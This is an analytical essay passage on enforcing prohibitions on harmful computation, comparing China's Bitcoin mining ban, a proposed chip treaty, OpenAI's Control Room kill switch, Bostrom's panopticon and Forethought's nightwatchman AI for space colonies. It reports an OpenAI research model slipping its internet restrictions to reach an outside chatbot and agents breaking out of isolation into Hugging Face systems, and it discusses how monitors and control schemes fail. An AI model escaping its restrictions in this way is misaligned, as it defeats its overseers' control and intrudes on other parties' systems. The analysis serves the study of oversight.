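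A stricter test would block many harmless objects. Farrar notes that gun parts can resemble pipes and hooks, and Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, gives the example of a model hand drill. *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explains that most printers receive only a long list of movements, with nothing to indicate what the finished object is for. Schneier, in *3D Printer Surveillance*, thinks the approach will fail for the same reason as copy protection, which also tries to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things.

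Owners might also build a printer that has no blocking software. In 2008 a printer from the RepRap project made the plastic parts for a copy of itself, although people still had to buy the motors and electronics. A machine that can make any other machine raises the same problem as an interpreter that can run any other program. Yudkowsky's solution was to let SysopMatter tools make only more SysopMatter.

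### Matter outside the Sysop's control

Yudkowsky's solution fails if anyone has even one unrestricted tool. A self-copying machine that started at one microgram and doubled in mass every day would, with enough energy, reach 10^15 kilograms in 80 days, roughly the mass of an asteroid ten kilometres across. It could run a simulated mind long before then, because a microgram of computronium would be enough. The Sysop would therefore have to keep such tools away from any uncontrolled asteroid, or place guards throughout it, to stop it from becoming a computer.

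Cutting off the energy would be difficult too. Sunlight at Pluto's distance delivers about 0.9 watts per square metre, enough for roughly 30,000 minds at 29 microwatts each. The Sysop would have to shade the asteroid or collect the light itself, and even then an owner could bring fuel. Stopping hidden computation would be easier if computers were still as inefficient as today's. A hidden data centre would need tonnes of equipment and produce megawatts of heat, so occasional patrols might find it in time.

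Yudkowsky supposed that unmodified biology could probably be safely free of the Sysop, but animals can suffer, and an owner could breed them to hurt them. He also said that SysopMatter would stay invisible until somebody tried to torture someone, so the Sysop could presumably act through the tools and buildings around an exempt animal. But if a person beat a dog with bare hands in an untouched forest, no SysopMatter would be nearby to stop it unless the Sysop had put some in the soil or the air.

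## What attempts to police computing on Earth show

No authority on Earth controls matter as completely as a Sysop would, but some already try to control computing. China has banned one kind of computation throughout its territory, and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has built a switch that can stop AI models on its research computers. Two more ambitious schemes have only been proposed. One is a treaty to prevent superintelligence, and the other would put cameras and microphones on every person in the world.

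### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency with a public record of transactions. Computers called miners compete to extend the record by guessing numbers until a fixed formula turns one of them into a sufficiently small result. The winner receives new bitcoins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes (10^18 guesses) per second, or EH/s.

Few computations would be easier to ban than Bitcoin mining, because the calculation is always the same and the specialised machines that miners use can do almost nothing else. Unlike someone running a torture simulation, miners also have to publish their winning guesses to get paid, so anyone can estimate the world's total hashrate from how quickly those guesses appear.

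The Chinese government announced its mining ban in June 2021, citing energy use and financial stability. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, shows that China's share of the world's hashrate was already falling, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. According to the same paper, the global hashrate dropped by 38% in June, and the mining in China reported by pools (groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the rewards) fell to effectively zero.

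China's estimated share of Bitcoin mining had risen from zero to 22.3% by September 2021 and was 21.1% in January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, put it at 14% at the end of October 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025), and at 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

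All these figures are uncertain because miners can hide where they are. The Cambridge estimates use locations reported by four mining pools with about 37% of the network's computing power, and a miner can appear to be in another country by connecting through a proxy, a computer that relays the miner's messages. Germany and Ireland had 3.1% and 2.0% of the reported computing power in January 2022, although the Cambridge Centre knew of no significant mining in either country.

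The Cambridge Centre doubted that China had gone from nothing to 30 EH/s within a month, since miners would have needed time to find or build that many hidden sites. It thought many had probably kept mining behind foreign proxies and then switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. Nearby proxies are more profitable, because a miner with a slow connection sometimes loses a reward to a faster rival. But proxies can't explain the 38% fall in the global hashrate, because they hide a machine's location without reducing the number of guesses it makes. Most Chinese miners therefore switched off in June, even if many soon restarted.

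Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that the firm combines pool data with sales of mining machines and information about the software they run. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) notes that the public data doesn't show where in China the mining takes place, though industry sources pointed to the Xinjiang region. Another firm, CryptoQuant, put China's share of Bitcoin mining at 15% to 20% in late 2025.

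The best evidence of mining in China that doesn't rely on internet locations comes from Canaan, which makes mining machines. Canaan got 2.8% of its revenue from China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Blockhead's *China reclaims position as major bitcoin mining hub despite 2021 ban* (2025). The University of Cambridge publicised a survey of 49 mining firms in 2025, but it had no data on China's share, as CoinGeek pointed out.

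China's share of mining has roughly halved since January 2022, but the amount of mining there has grown. The Cambridge figures imply about 40 EH/s in China in that month, while Philpot's estimate for 2026 is 115 EH/s. The two sources use different methods. Electricity use may not have tripled either, because newer machines make more guesses per joule. Even so, a great deal of mining continues despite the ban. Miners avoid attention by using small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid.

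The ban also moved much of the mining abroad. By late December 2021 the global hashrate had almost fully recovered, and the United States and Kazakhstan had gained the largest shares. Research cited by the Cambridge Centre found that the move worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. This harm came on top of whatever the state spent on enforcement and the miners lost.

A ban on torture simulations would probably displace less activity than a ban on cryptocurrency mining. When one miner stops, the others earn more, so new miners have a reason to start. Stopping a torture simulation gives nobody else a reason to start one. But a person determined to run one could still move to a country without a ban, and the victims would be no better off.

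Cutting off electricity can work better than a law. Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes damaged its energy infrastructure in February 2026. Philpot reports that Venezuela's hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s even though the government reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May. Most of the mining there is thought to belong to the state, which was cracking down on private miners while it kept mining.

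### A treaty that limits chips and training

A ban meant to prevent a worldwide catastrophe has to cover every country, because the computation can otherwise move to a country without one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

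The treaty would forbid anyone from training an AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, while smaller runs would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would have forbidden it.

Authorities would also have to know where the chips are. Under the treaty, chips kept together would have to be in a monitored facility if their combined computing power exceeded that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence work, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory, which is practical because only a few companies make them.

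Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. They would start by checking whether the chips were training a new model or only running an existing one, and devices built into the chips might later do some of this checking. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and the coalition could even disrupt their projects.

If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second and spends half its time on useful work, a group of 16 H100s outside the system would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. Its owner could therefore secretly carry out training that requires approval, but would take years to reach the forbidden scale. A hundred such groups could reach that scale in about two weeks if the owner could link them efficiently, though an organisation that bought $50 million worth of chips would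 be much easier to notice.

Better algorithms would weaken the limits even if everyone obeyed them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years at that rate, 10^22 operations would achieve what now takes 10^24, and nobody would be monitoring training of that size. To maintain the same protection, the authorities would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to one after about two and a half years. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

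The treaty would therefore also restrict research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. If algorithms kept improving anyway, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

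The same limits would do little against simulated suffering. On Carlsmith's central estimate, 16 H100s could run 16 human minds without any inspection. If a mind needs a thousand times as much computation, the same chips could run one at 1.6% of normal speed. The treaty would also let monitored chips keep running existing AI models, so if one of those models could suffer, making it suffer would be legal. An inspector can tell training from ordinary use without knowing anything about experience, but would have no such simple test for enforcing a ban on suffering.

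Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips, even though newly made ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The same is true of cruelty, since a million hidden chips can hold the same number of victims whether they make up a tenth of the world's computing power or a thousandth.

Scher and colleagues did not estimate the total cost of the scheme. They accepted that the world would lose some benefits of better AI, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that secrets might leak through inspections. They also acknowledged that the political will for such a treaty did not exist, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would work.

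### A fleet with one owner

A company that polices its own computers already knows where they are, while treaty inspectors have to plan for owners who hide their chips. On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to AI model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's software requests an identification number from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system or a researcher cancels the number in Control Room, and the engine then rejects all further requests from the job. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the engines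 briefly store recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

Control Room requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the job is safe. If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject every request. This prevents dangerous work from continuing during the failure, but also stops harmless work.

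Ownership makes all this much easier. OpenAI can require every job on its computers to register, and no user has a right to refuse. It can also choose where to put the check. Raj reports that research programs are scattered and change often, while all requests for model output pass through a few standard routes. Placing the check on those routes means OpenAI doesn't have to rely on each program to obey an order to stop. China would have had the same power over miners if every mining machine had needed the government's permission before each batch of guesses.

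In September, OpenAI detected a problem with a research model but didn't stop it promptly. The model had found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert, which a person acknowledged, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

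CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only once somebody has decided to stop the job. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that, under a rule OpenAI introduced in August, staff must halt a flagged process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Half an hour may be acceptable for today's models, but to a mind running a million times faster than a human one, even 35 seconds would feel like more than a year.

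Control Room also stops only the model's output. The rest of the job can keep running, so it would not end a simulation of a mind that was part of the job's own software. It also cannot stop anything on somebody else's computers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation during security tests and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier models now train without live internet access, and that the company constantly has its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses.

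eWeek describes the added work of OpenAI's safeguards as substantial, and OpenAI says that its safety requirements slow down the release of new models. CIOL notes that the company has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Without those figures, nobody outside can judge how much harmless research the system interrupts.

A single owner can control everyone who uses its computers, but somebody else has to control the owner. If OpenAI's management wanted to run a prohibited computation, it could decline to order a halt. The company has agreed to give four outside groups access to its models and in some cases its monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California's attorney general has also sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Unlike OpenAI,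 a Sysop would have no court or government above it.

### Watching people instead of computers

Another approach is to watch the people who start computations. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considered what a civilisation could do if somebody discovered an easy way to destroy a city. He assumed that more than one person in a million might want to destroy one whatever the punishment. That would be over 7,700 people worldwide, and random audits would not deter them.

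His example of a solution is the "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to an official, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors. The system blurs intimate parts of the body, and both software and people monitor the officials to prevent abuse.

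Bostrom calculated that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global output if the system's cost fell to about $140 per person per year, a price he assumed rather than predicted. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total is about $1.1 trillion. That was roughly 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates and 0.8% after adjusting for price differences between countries, so his figure holds only on the adjusted measure. He thought the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

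Whether $140 would be enough depends mostly on false alarms. If the software flags one person in 1,000 at any moment and each official can watch one person, the system needs 7.7 million officials on duty day and night, which takes about 32 million people working 40 hours a week. Paying each of them $33,000 a year would leave nothing in the budget for tags or computers. If the software flags one person in 100,000, the officials' pay would take only 1% of the budget.

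Bostrom points out that the authorities running the panopticon would not have to break encryption, because they could see everything people typed and everything on their screens. An owner who wrote a torture program and then encrypted it would be caught while writing it. But this surveillance works only when a person gives the computer recognisable instructions. It wouldn't reveal minds that arose by accident inside a program, or programs that other programs wrote.

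Bostrom listed serious objections to his own example. A dictator could use the system to suppress rebellion, a majority could use it to force its beliefs on everyone, and people who knew they were being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. He thought full protection would also require strong global governance, since some governments would refuse to monitor their citizens. If an oppressive ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently.

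*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that surveillance and world government would carry catastrophic risks of their own. A commenter replied that Bostrom would agree, and that he had presented the protection these measures offer as one reason for them, not as a final verdict. The post's author conceded that some of the wording had been careless. The disagreement is therefore about how the risks compare, and Bostrom explicitly declined to weigh them.

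He also considered building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused until an emergency. This would protect privacy in normal times, but a government could turn the system on for bad reasons as easily as for good ones.

### What would still work with better computers

The table compares how each scheme handles the four tasks of a monitor.

| Scheme | Finding | Knowing | Judging | Stopping |
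|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's mining ban | Hard when sites are small and off the grid | Easy, because the machines have one use | Easy, because all mining is illegal | Many miners moved or hid |
| Superintelligence treaty | Sales records, intelligence and electricity use | Inspectors with access to the chips | Mostly by counting operations | Sanctions, then disruption |
| OpenAI's Control Room | Jobs must register | Separate monitoring systems | Safety cases, software and staff | Engines refuse requests within 35 seconds |
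| Bostrom's panopticon | A tag on every person | Cameras see keyboards and screens | Software, then officials | Warnings, then police |

China had the easiest judgement to make but still could not find all the machines. OpenAI can find its machines with almost no difficulty, but its judgement is much harder because the same model can do useful research or attack another company. A civilisation that wanted to prevent simulated suffering would face both problems, and would also have to define suffering, which is harder than defining anything these schemes target.

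The methods for finding computers depend heavily on today's technology. The treaty works only while powerful chips are expensive and come from a few factories. At the Landauer limit, a mind could run on 29 microwatts, too little for inspectors looking for unusual electricity use to notice.

Bitcoin mining is a misleading guide here, because miners compete for a limited reward. When more efficient machines appear, miners who can afford the electricity run more of them to keep up with their rivals, so mining still uses a lot of power. Someone who wants to torture one simulated mind has no rivals to keep up with, and needs less power as computers become more efficient.

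The panopticon's low price also depends on there being far fewer people than computations. Watching a person type a few characters a second takes much less work than watching a computer perform billions of operations in that time. If most citizens were software, they would have no keyboards or screens, and a tag would have to read the computation that made up each citizen's mind.

The most useful feature of Control Room, an engine that requires permission before each request, doesn't depend on scarce chips or large power draw. The engine only has to look up a number, whatever the request contains, so the check could remain a tiny part of the work even on computronium. Random audits would also carry over, since their odds of detecting a violation don't depend on the hardware. But both methods work only on computers that the authority controls or knows about, and deciding what to permit would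 be as difficult as before.

Timing matters for the same reason. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will be harder to track the longer governments wait. Bostrom thought a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, while a new danger might leave only days or hours to respond. A civilisation that built its permission system first, as Yudkowsky wanted, could put the check into every new computer from the start.

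## Enforcing prohibitions across interstellar distances

A check in every computer works only while somebody can stop people from building computers without one. On Earth, inspectors could reach an illegal factory within a day or two. Settlers around another star could build such a factory and run unrestricted computers for years before anyone on Earth knew.

### Why punishment comes too late

To punish a crime, somebody has to hear about it and then reach the criminal. If the two are D light-years apart and the responding fleet travels at a fraction v of the speed of light, this takes at least

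D + D/v

years. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light would reach Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light-years away, about 13 years after the crime. It would reach the Andromeda galaxy after 7.5 million years.

Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. A message takes about 17 times as long to reach Alpha Centauri and ten million times as long to reach Andromeda. Nobody knows how quickly a government loses control as the delay grows, so Earth might still govern Alpha Centauri, but it could hardly govern Andromeda.

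Distance also weakens the motive to respond. A war fleet takes a lot of resources, and the inhabitants of each galaxy would rather strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to others. The fleet may also lose if stars are easier to defend than to conquer.

A fleet sent to enforce a prohibition could make a thief return a stolen star system, but it would arrive too late to prevent the suffering of victims in a torture simulation. Nobody could respond to vacuum decay, because it would spread at the speed of light and destroy them as soon as they could detect it.

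Ordinary agreements face the same delay. Forethought gives the example of Earl, on Earth, who agrees to run hedonium if Andy, in Andromeda, runs copies of Earl. If Andy cheats from the start, Earl keeps running hedonium for two million years before he finds out.

### A guard on every probe

In August 2026, Forethought proposed sending the enforcer along with the settlers. The proposal takes its name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", whose only role is to protect people from violence, theft and broken contracts.

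Before launching any probes, people might settle the rules and also wait until technology had almost stopped advancing, so that they knew which dangers the nightwatchman had to prevent. Every probe would then carry a nightwatchman, though Forethought would exempt probes that travel very slowly or carry no self-replicating machines. It warns against sending the nightwatchmen later, because settlers with a head start might outrun or overpower them. If a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light, even a radio signal sent a year later takes 99 years to reach it.

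In the new star system, the nightwatchman would keep enough power to defeat everyone else there. It would monitor industrial growth and make sure that each new superintelligence either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. Fehlinger objected that a Sysop would have to out-think any alliance of its clients. A nightwatchman would have an easier start because it arrives when the colony is a single probe, so it only has to stop rivals from growing rather than overtake them.

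The nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusted, would audit how people used computers and other resources and intervene before anyone did something prohibited.

The nightwatchman would let a probe leave only with a copy of itself on board. If the first colonies have working nightwatchmen, and every working nightwatchman enforces this rule, then every later colony has one too. Early failures matter most, because if a colony's nightwatchman fails, all the colonies descended from it could start without one. If each colony founds two others, a colony ten generations after the first is the ancestor of about a thousandth of the first colony's later descendants.

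Legitimate authorities would send updates, for instance after a vote to add a prohibition or the discovery of a new way to destroy the universe. Forethought expects few such discoveries, because scientists should have made most of them before the first launch. Votes would be slow, because a ballot from a colony 1,000 light-years away takes 1,000 years to arrive and the result takes another 1,000 years to get back. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will stop receiving messages, and whatever rules they have by then will be permanent.

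The nightwatchmen also need a way to recognise a genuine update, because anyone who stole or forged the authority's digital signature could rewrite the rules for every star system their message reached.

### Earlier versions

Forethought took the idea from a sentence in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement suggests putting a nightwatchman on every probe to stop colonies from seizing space resources that belong to others. The scenario's bans on slavery and torture are separate rules. Forethought says the idea is older than the supplement and credits Avi Parrack, who had suggested a powerful but "verifiably restrained" system in a forum comment.

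Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) describes a version for Earth that uses artificial superintelligence (ASI). Neyman, who works on AI alignment, wrote it after visiting Forethought for a week, though Forethought did not endorse it. He later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had thought about something very similar in 2022.

Neyman expects the arrival of superintelligence to be dangerous even if engineers know how to make it safe, because a country that is falling behind might start a war. He proposes that the leading powers jointly build a "nightwatchman", an AI that would keep the peace. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the nightwatchman would first warn Russia that the invasion would fail, then destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. It would leave individual murders to national police. It would also audit or prevent rival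 superintelligences, and keep improving itself so that other AIs could safely improve too.

| | Neyman | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Earth | Every probe to another star | Every inhabited star system |
| Main task | Prevent wars, mass killing and rival superintelligences | Prevent colonies from seizing others' resources | Prevent seizures, destruction of the universe and astronomical suffering |
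| Simulated suffering | No specific rule | Separate ban on torture | Part of the nightwatchman's code |
| Who changes the rules | The major powers, by consensus | Markets and voters | Legitimate authorities, by sending updates |

A commenter asked Neyman why the powers would need a superintelligence to bind them to an agreement when they could already threaten a nuclear attack on anyone who broke it. That threat might be enough on Earth, where a missile can cross an ocean in half an hour, but it would not work between galaxies, where retaliation would take too long to arrive. The case for a nightwatchman is therefore stronger in space than in the setting Neyman had in mind.

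He suggested that when a rule was ambiguous, the nightwatchman might simulate a panel of people and adopt whatever they agreed on. This would be dangerous for a system that also had to prevent simulated suffering, because a detailed enough simulation would create the panel's members and then delete them. Yudkowsky wanted nonperson predicates to prevent this kind of accident.

### The reliability requirement

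Forethought uses "100% reliability" to mean that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one. If each of N star systems has a chance p of failing, the expected number is Np. A billion galaxies with a million settled systems each would contain 10^15 systems in total, so p must be below 10^-15 to keep the expected number below one.

That would still be too risky if one failure could destroy everything. If p is exactly 10^-15 and failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a p of about 10^-17. Since p covers the nightwatchman's whole period of duty, the chance of failure must average about 10^-28 per system per year if that period lasts 100 billion years. Aviation regulators, by comparison, allow a critical aircraft system about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours,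 or roughly one in 100,000 years of continuous flight.

The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, points out that 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. If each system had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of triggering vacuum decay, we would expect about 100 of them to trigger it in the first century.

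The requirement is looser if few people would ever try to destroy the universe. If only one system in a million ever contains somebody able and willing to do so, each nightwatchman's chance of failing can be a million times higher. But Forethought expects cultures to drift apart, and thinks that across billions of galaxies some are bound to go wrong. Physical limits may help more. Damon Binder estimates about a 25% chance that anyone could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, even with the most advanced technology possible.

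Nobody can hope that physics will rule out simulated torture in the same way, but a ban on it can tolerate more failures. If one nightwatchman in a million failed, a billion star systems would be unguarded, while the other 99.9999% would still be protected.

Backups can make failure very unlikely. If a nightwatchman has five independent safeguards, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 10^-15. But if a single cause has a one-in-a-million chance of defeating all five, the overall risk stays at about one in a million, however many safeguards the designers add.

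### Identical and varied designs

A flaw in the nightwatchman's program is such a cause, because every copy has it. Suppose a design has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets people defeat the nightwatchman. If all 10^15 nightwatchmen share the design, there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that all do. If each has its own design with an independent 1% chance, about 10^13 will almost certainly be flawed. The expected number is the same in both cases.

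If a prohibited computation could destroy the universe, identical copies are much safer, because one failure is enough and varied designs make at least one almost certain. If the computation would cause suffering, identical copies carry a 1% chance of losing all protection, while varied designs are almost certain to lose a hundredth of it. The expected amount of suffering is the same, so only someone especially afraid of the worst outcome has a reason to prefer variety.

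Forethought worries most that a bug could make the nightwatchmen dangerous, since they would be the strongest power in every star system. It suggests using several very different designs that enforce the same policy, but notes that each added design increases the chance that at least one is flawed. The table shows this for designs that each have an independent 1% chance of a flaw.

| Number of designs | At least one is flawed | All are flawed |
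|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 10^-20 |
| 100 | 63% | 10^-200 |

A civilisation could instead put the same three designs in every star system and allow a launch or a computation only if all three approved it. A prohibited act would then succeed only if all three designs were flawed. If their flaws were independent, the chance of this would be one in a million, regardless of the number of systems. The flaws may not be independent, particularly if the same people wrote the definition of suffering for all three. Any of the three could also block something harmless, and one might attack the other two.

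Neyman considers something similar for Earth. A Chinese nightwatchman might oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. Alternatively, separate systems might handle choosing an action, checking that it was within the rules and carrying it out. He leaves open what would happen if the American and Chinese nightwatchmen disagreed about Taiwan.

Random copying errors are a much smaller problem than design flaws. If each nightwatchman checks its copy against a 256-bit fingerprint of the original, a corrupted copy will pass about once in 10^77 times. Deliberate attacks are harder to stop, because people in 10^15 star systems could look for a weakness in the same program. Anyone who found one could broadcast it at the speed of light, so a warning sent afterwards could never overtake the broadcast.

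### What the nightwatchman would have to watch

Forethought compares its audits to the tags in Bostrom's panopticon, but hopes that only large industrial technology will need watching. Watching only that technology may be enough to enforce bans on launches and superweapons. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4 × 10^16 joules, the energy of about three million tonnes of TNT. The launch equipment would be hard to hide from a nightwatchman in the same star system.

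The same energy could run a human mind at the Landauer limit for 15 trillion years, so a small torture simulation does not need a large facility. However, Forethought's code would prohibit only astronomical suffering, which it describes as many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming.

Even suffering on that scale might be easy to hide. Roughly 30 billion farmed land animals are alive at any time. If simulating each one took as much computation as simulating a human mind, simulating them all would take 870 kilowatts at the Landauer limit. A simulation with a million times as many victims would take 870 gigawatts, which is about a quarter of the electricity the world uses today but only one part in 440 trillion of the Sun's output. In a star system that used all of its star's light, a nightwatchman that monitored only the largest facilities could easily miss it.

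To prevent such suffering, the nightwatchman would have to know what ordinary computers were running, or let them run only programs it had approved. It would then face all the difficulties a Sysop would, including encryption and the lack of a definition of suffering. Fairly light surveillance might be enough to enforce two of Forethought's three prohibitions, but the third could require almost total surveillance.

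The exemption for slow probes has the same weakness. A slow ship without self-copying machines can't win a race for other people's stars, but its computer could run simulations of people being tortured throughout the voyage. At a thousandth of the speed of light, Bradbury could run such simulations for about 6,500 years before reaching the nearest brown dwarf. Enforcing a ban on simulated suffering therefore requires inspecting every ship that leaves, however slow.

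### Lock-in, privacy and power

A nightwatchman that nobody can overthrow might enforce a bad code forever. Forethought answers that a short code, chosen after long reflection, preserves more freedom than filling space with hedonium or letting a wise AI make every important decision. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also recommends making new global institutions explicitly temporary. A time limit would suit a peacekeeper on Earth, but a temporary institution is a poor safeguard against torture, because a patient owner could wait for it to expire.

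Even the rule about property could lock in a lot, because somebody has to decide who owns each galaxy before a nightwatchman can protect it. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the scenario would let people trade their claims in space for wealth on Earth, so whoever was rich when superintelligence arrived could end up with most of the galaxies. A thousand galaxies can support about a thousand times as many years of life as one, so the poor would die much sooner. The post suggests banning the sale of claims or releasing space gradually. The supplement itself considers releasing 10% of resources at first, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium.

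A nightwatchman could make gradual release possible by stopping anyone from taking what has not yet been released, and Neyman wants his version to do this. He compares early claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gave up its parts of Canada in exchange for all of the Milky Way except Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by that treaty, because its signatories could not have known what they were trading.

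Settlers might also lock in their own values. A commenter on *AI 2040* asked what would stop people from telling their AIs to keep them faithful to a religion forever, and another suggested a right to leave. Forethought's short code would permit a colony that did this. A right to leave might do little for people who live as software if their rulers controlled the computers they ran on, unless the nightwatchman would move them itself.

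Forethought accepts that surveillance would make the future worse for some people. It proposes matching the surveillance to the danger, so that a few people might evade taxes but nobody could work on vacuum decay unnoticed. It also refers to structured transparency, in which a system inspects private data but reveals only the answer to an agreed question. This limits what other people learn, but the nightwatchman still has to read everything relevant, which could include every thought of a citizen who is software.

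The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, even through vacuum decay. Most lives may come after that point, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. Forethought acknowledges that the nightwatchmen would not prevent suffering after the switch-off. If only one life in a million comes before it, they can protect at most about a millionth of the potential victims.

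The most serious objection is that a government could use a nightwatchman's surveillance to find dissidents, which is why Forethought would not trust any government with one today. Forethought expects engineers to be able to build AI systems that provably do nothing beyond a precisely specified task, and would probably oppose the proposal if they could not. The plan in *AI 2040* divides power in a similar way. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that AIs would eventually control a "sovereignty layer" that included nuclear weapons, and that they would refuse a coup leader's order to launch them. Human leaders would continue to decide ordinary policy.

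Forethought's condition is hardest to meet for a rule against suffering. Engineers might prove that a nightwatchman enforces a precise rule about launches, but nobody knows how to write a precise rule about suffering, so they can't prove that a nightwatchman enforces it correctly. They could send the nightwatchman out with the rules on property and the destruction of the universe, and add the rule on suffering later. But the colonies could run torture simulations until the update arrived, and some might be too far away to receive it by the time it was sent.

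### Sandberg's alternative

In his August 2001 message, Sandberg rejected the choice between a Sysop and total death. He proposed that humanity spread out and keep changing, with many groups developing their own defences. Disasters would happen, and people would respond with countermeasures. He called this an "eternally growing selforganised critical state". Physicists use the term self-organised criticality for systems such as a growing sandpile, which has many small avalanches and a few large ones but keeps growing.

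He feared that if a Sysop's search for threats triggered one, everyone could die because the Sysop had denied them the dispersal and freedom that might have saved some. He also questioned the assumption that new technologies would be instantly and thoroughly devastating. He admitted that his proposal was messy and hard to analyse, which put it at a disadvantage against ideas that are easy to state.

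Dispersal protects well against local disasters. If 100 colonies each have an independent 50% chance of destruction, the chance that all of them perish is about 8 × 10^-31. But if any colony can destroy all the others, each new colony adds to the danger. If each colony has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that all are destroyed is about 10% with 100 colonies and more than 99.99% with 10,000. Sandberg's proposal is therefore better than a nightwatchman if every disaster stays local, but much worse if vacuum decay is possible.

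It does little about simulated suffering in either case. Countermeasures develop because people who come under attack can fight back or escape, and others learn from what happened to them. The victims of a private torture simulation cannot fight back or escape, and their neighbours may never find out they existed.
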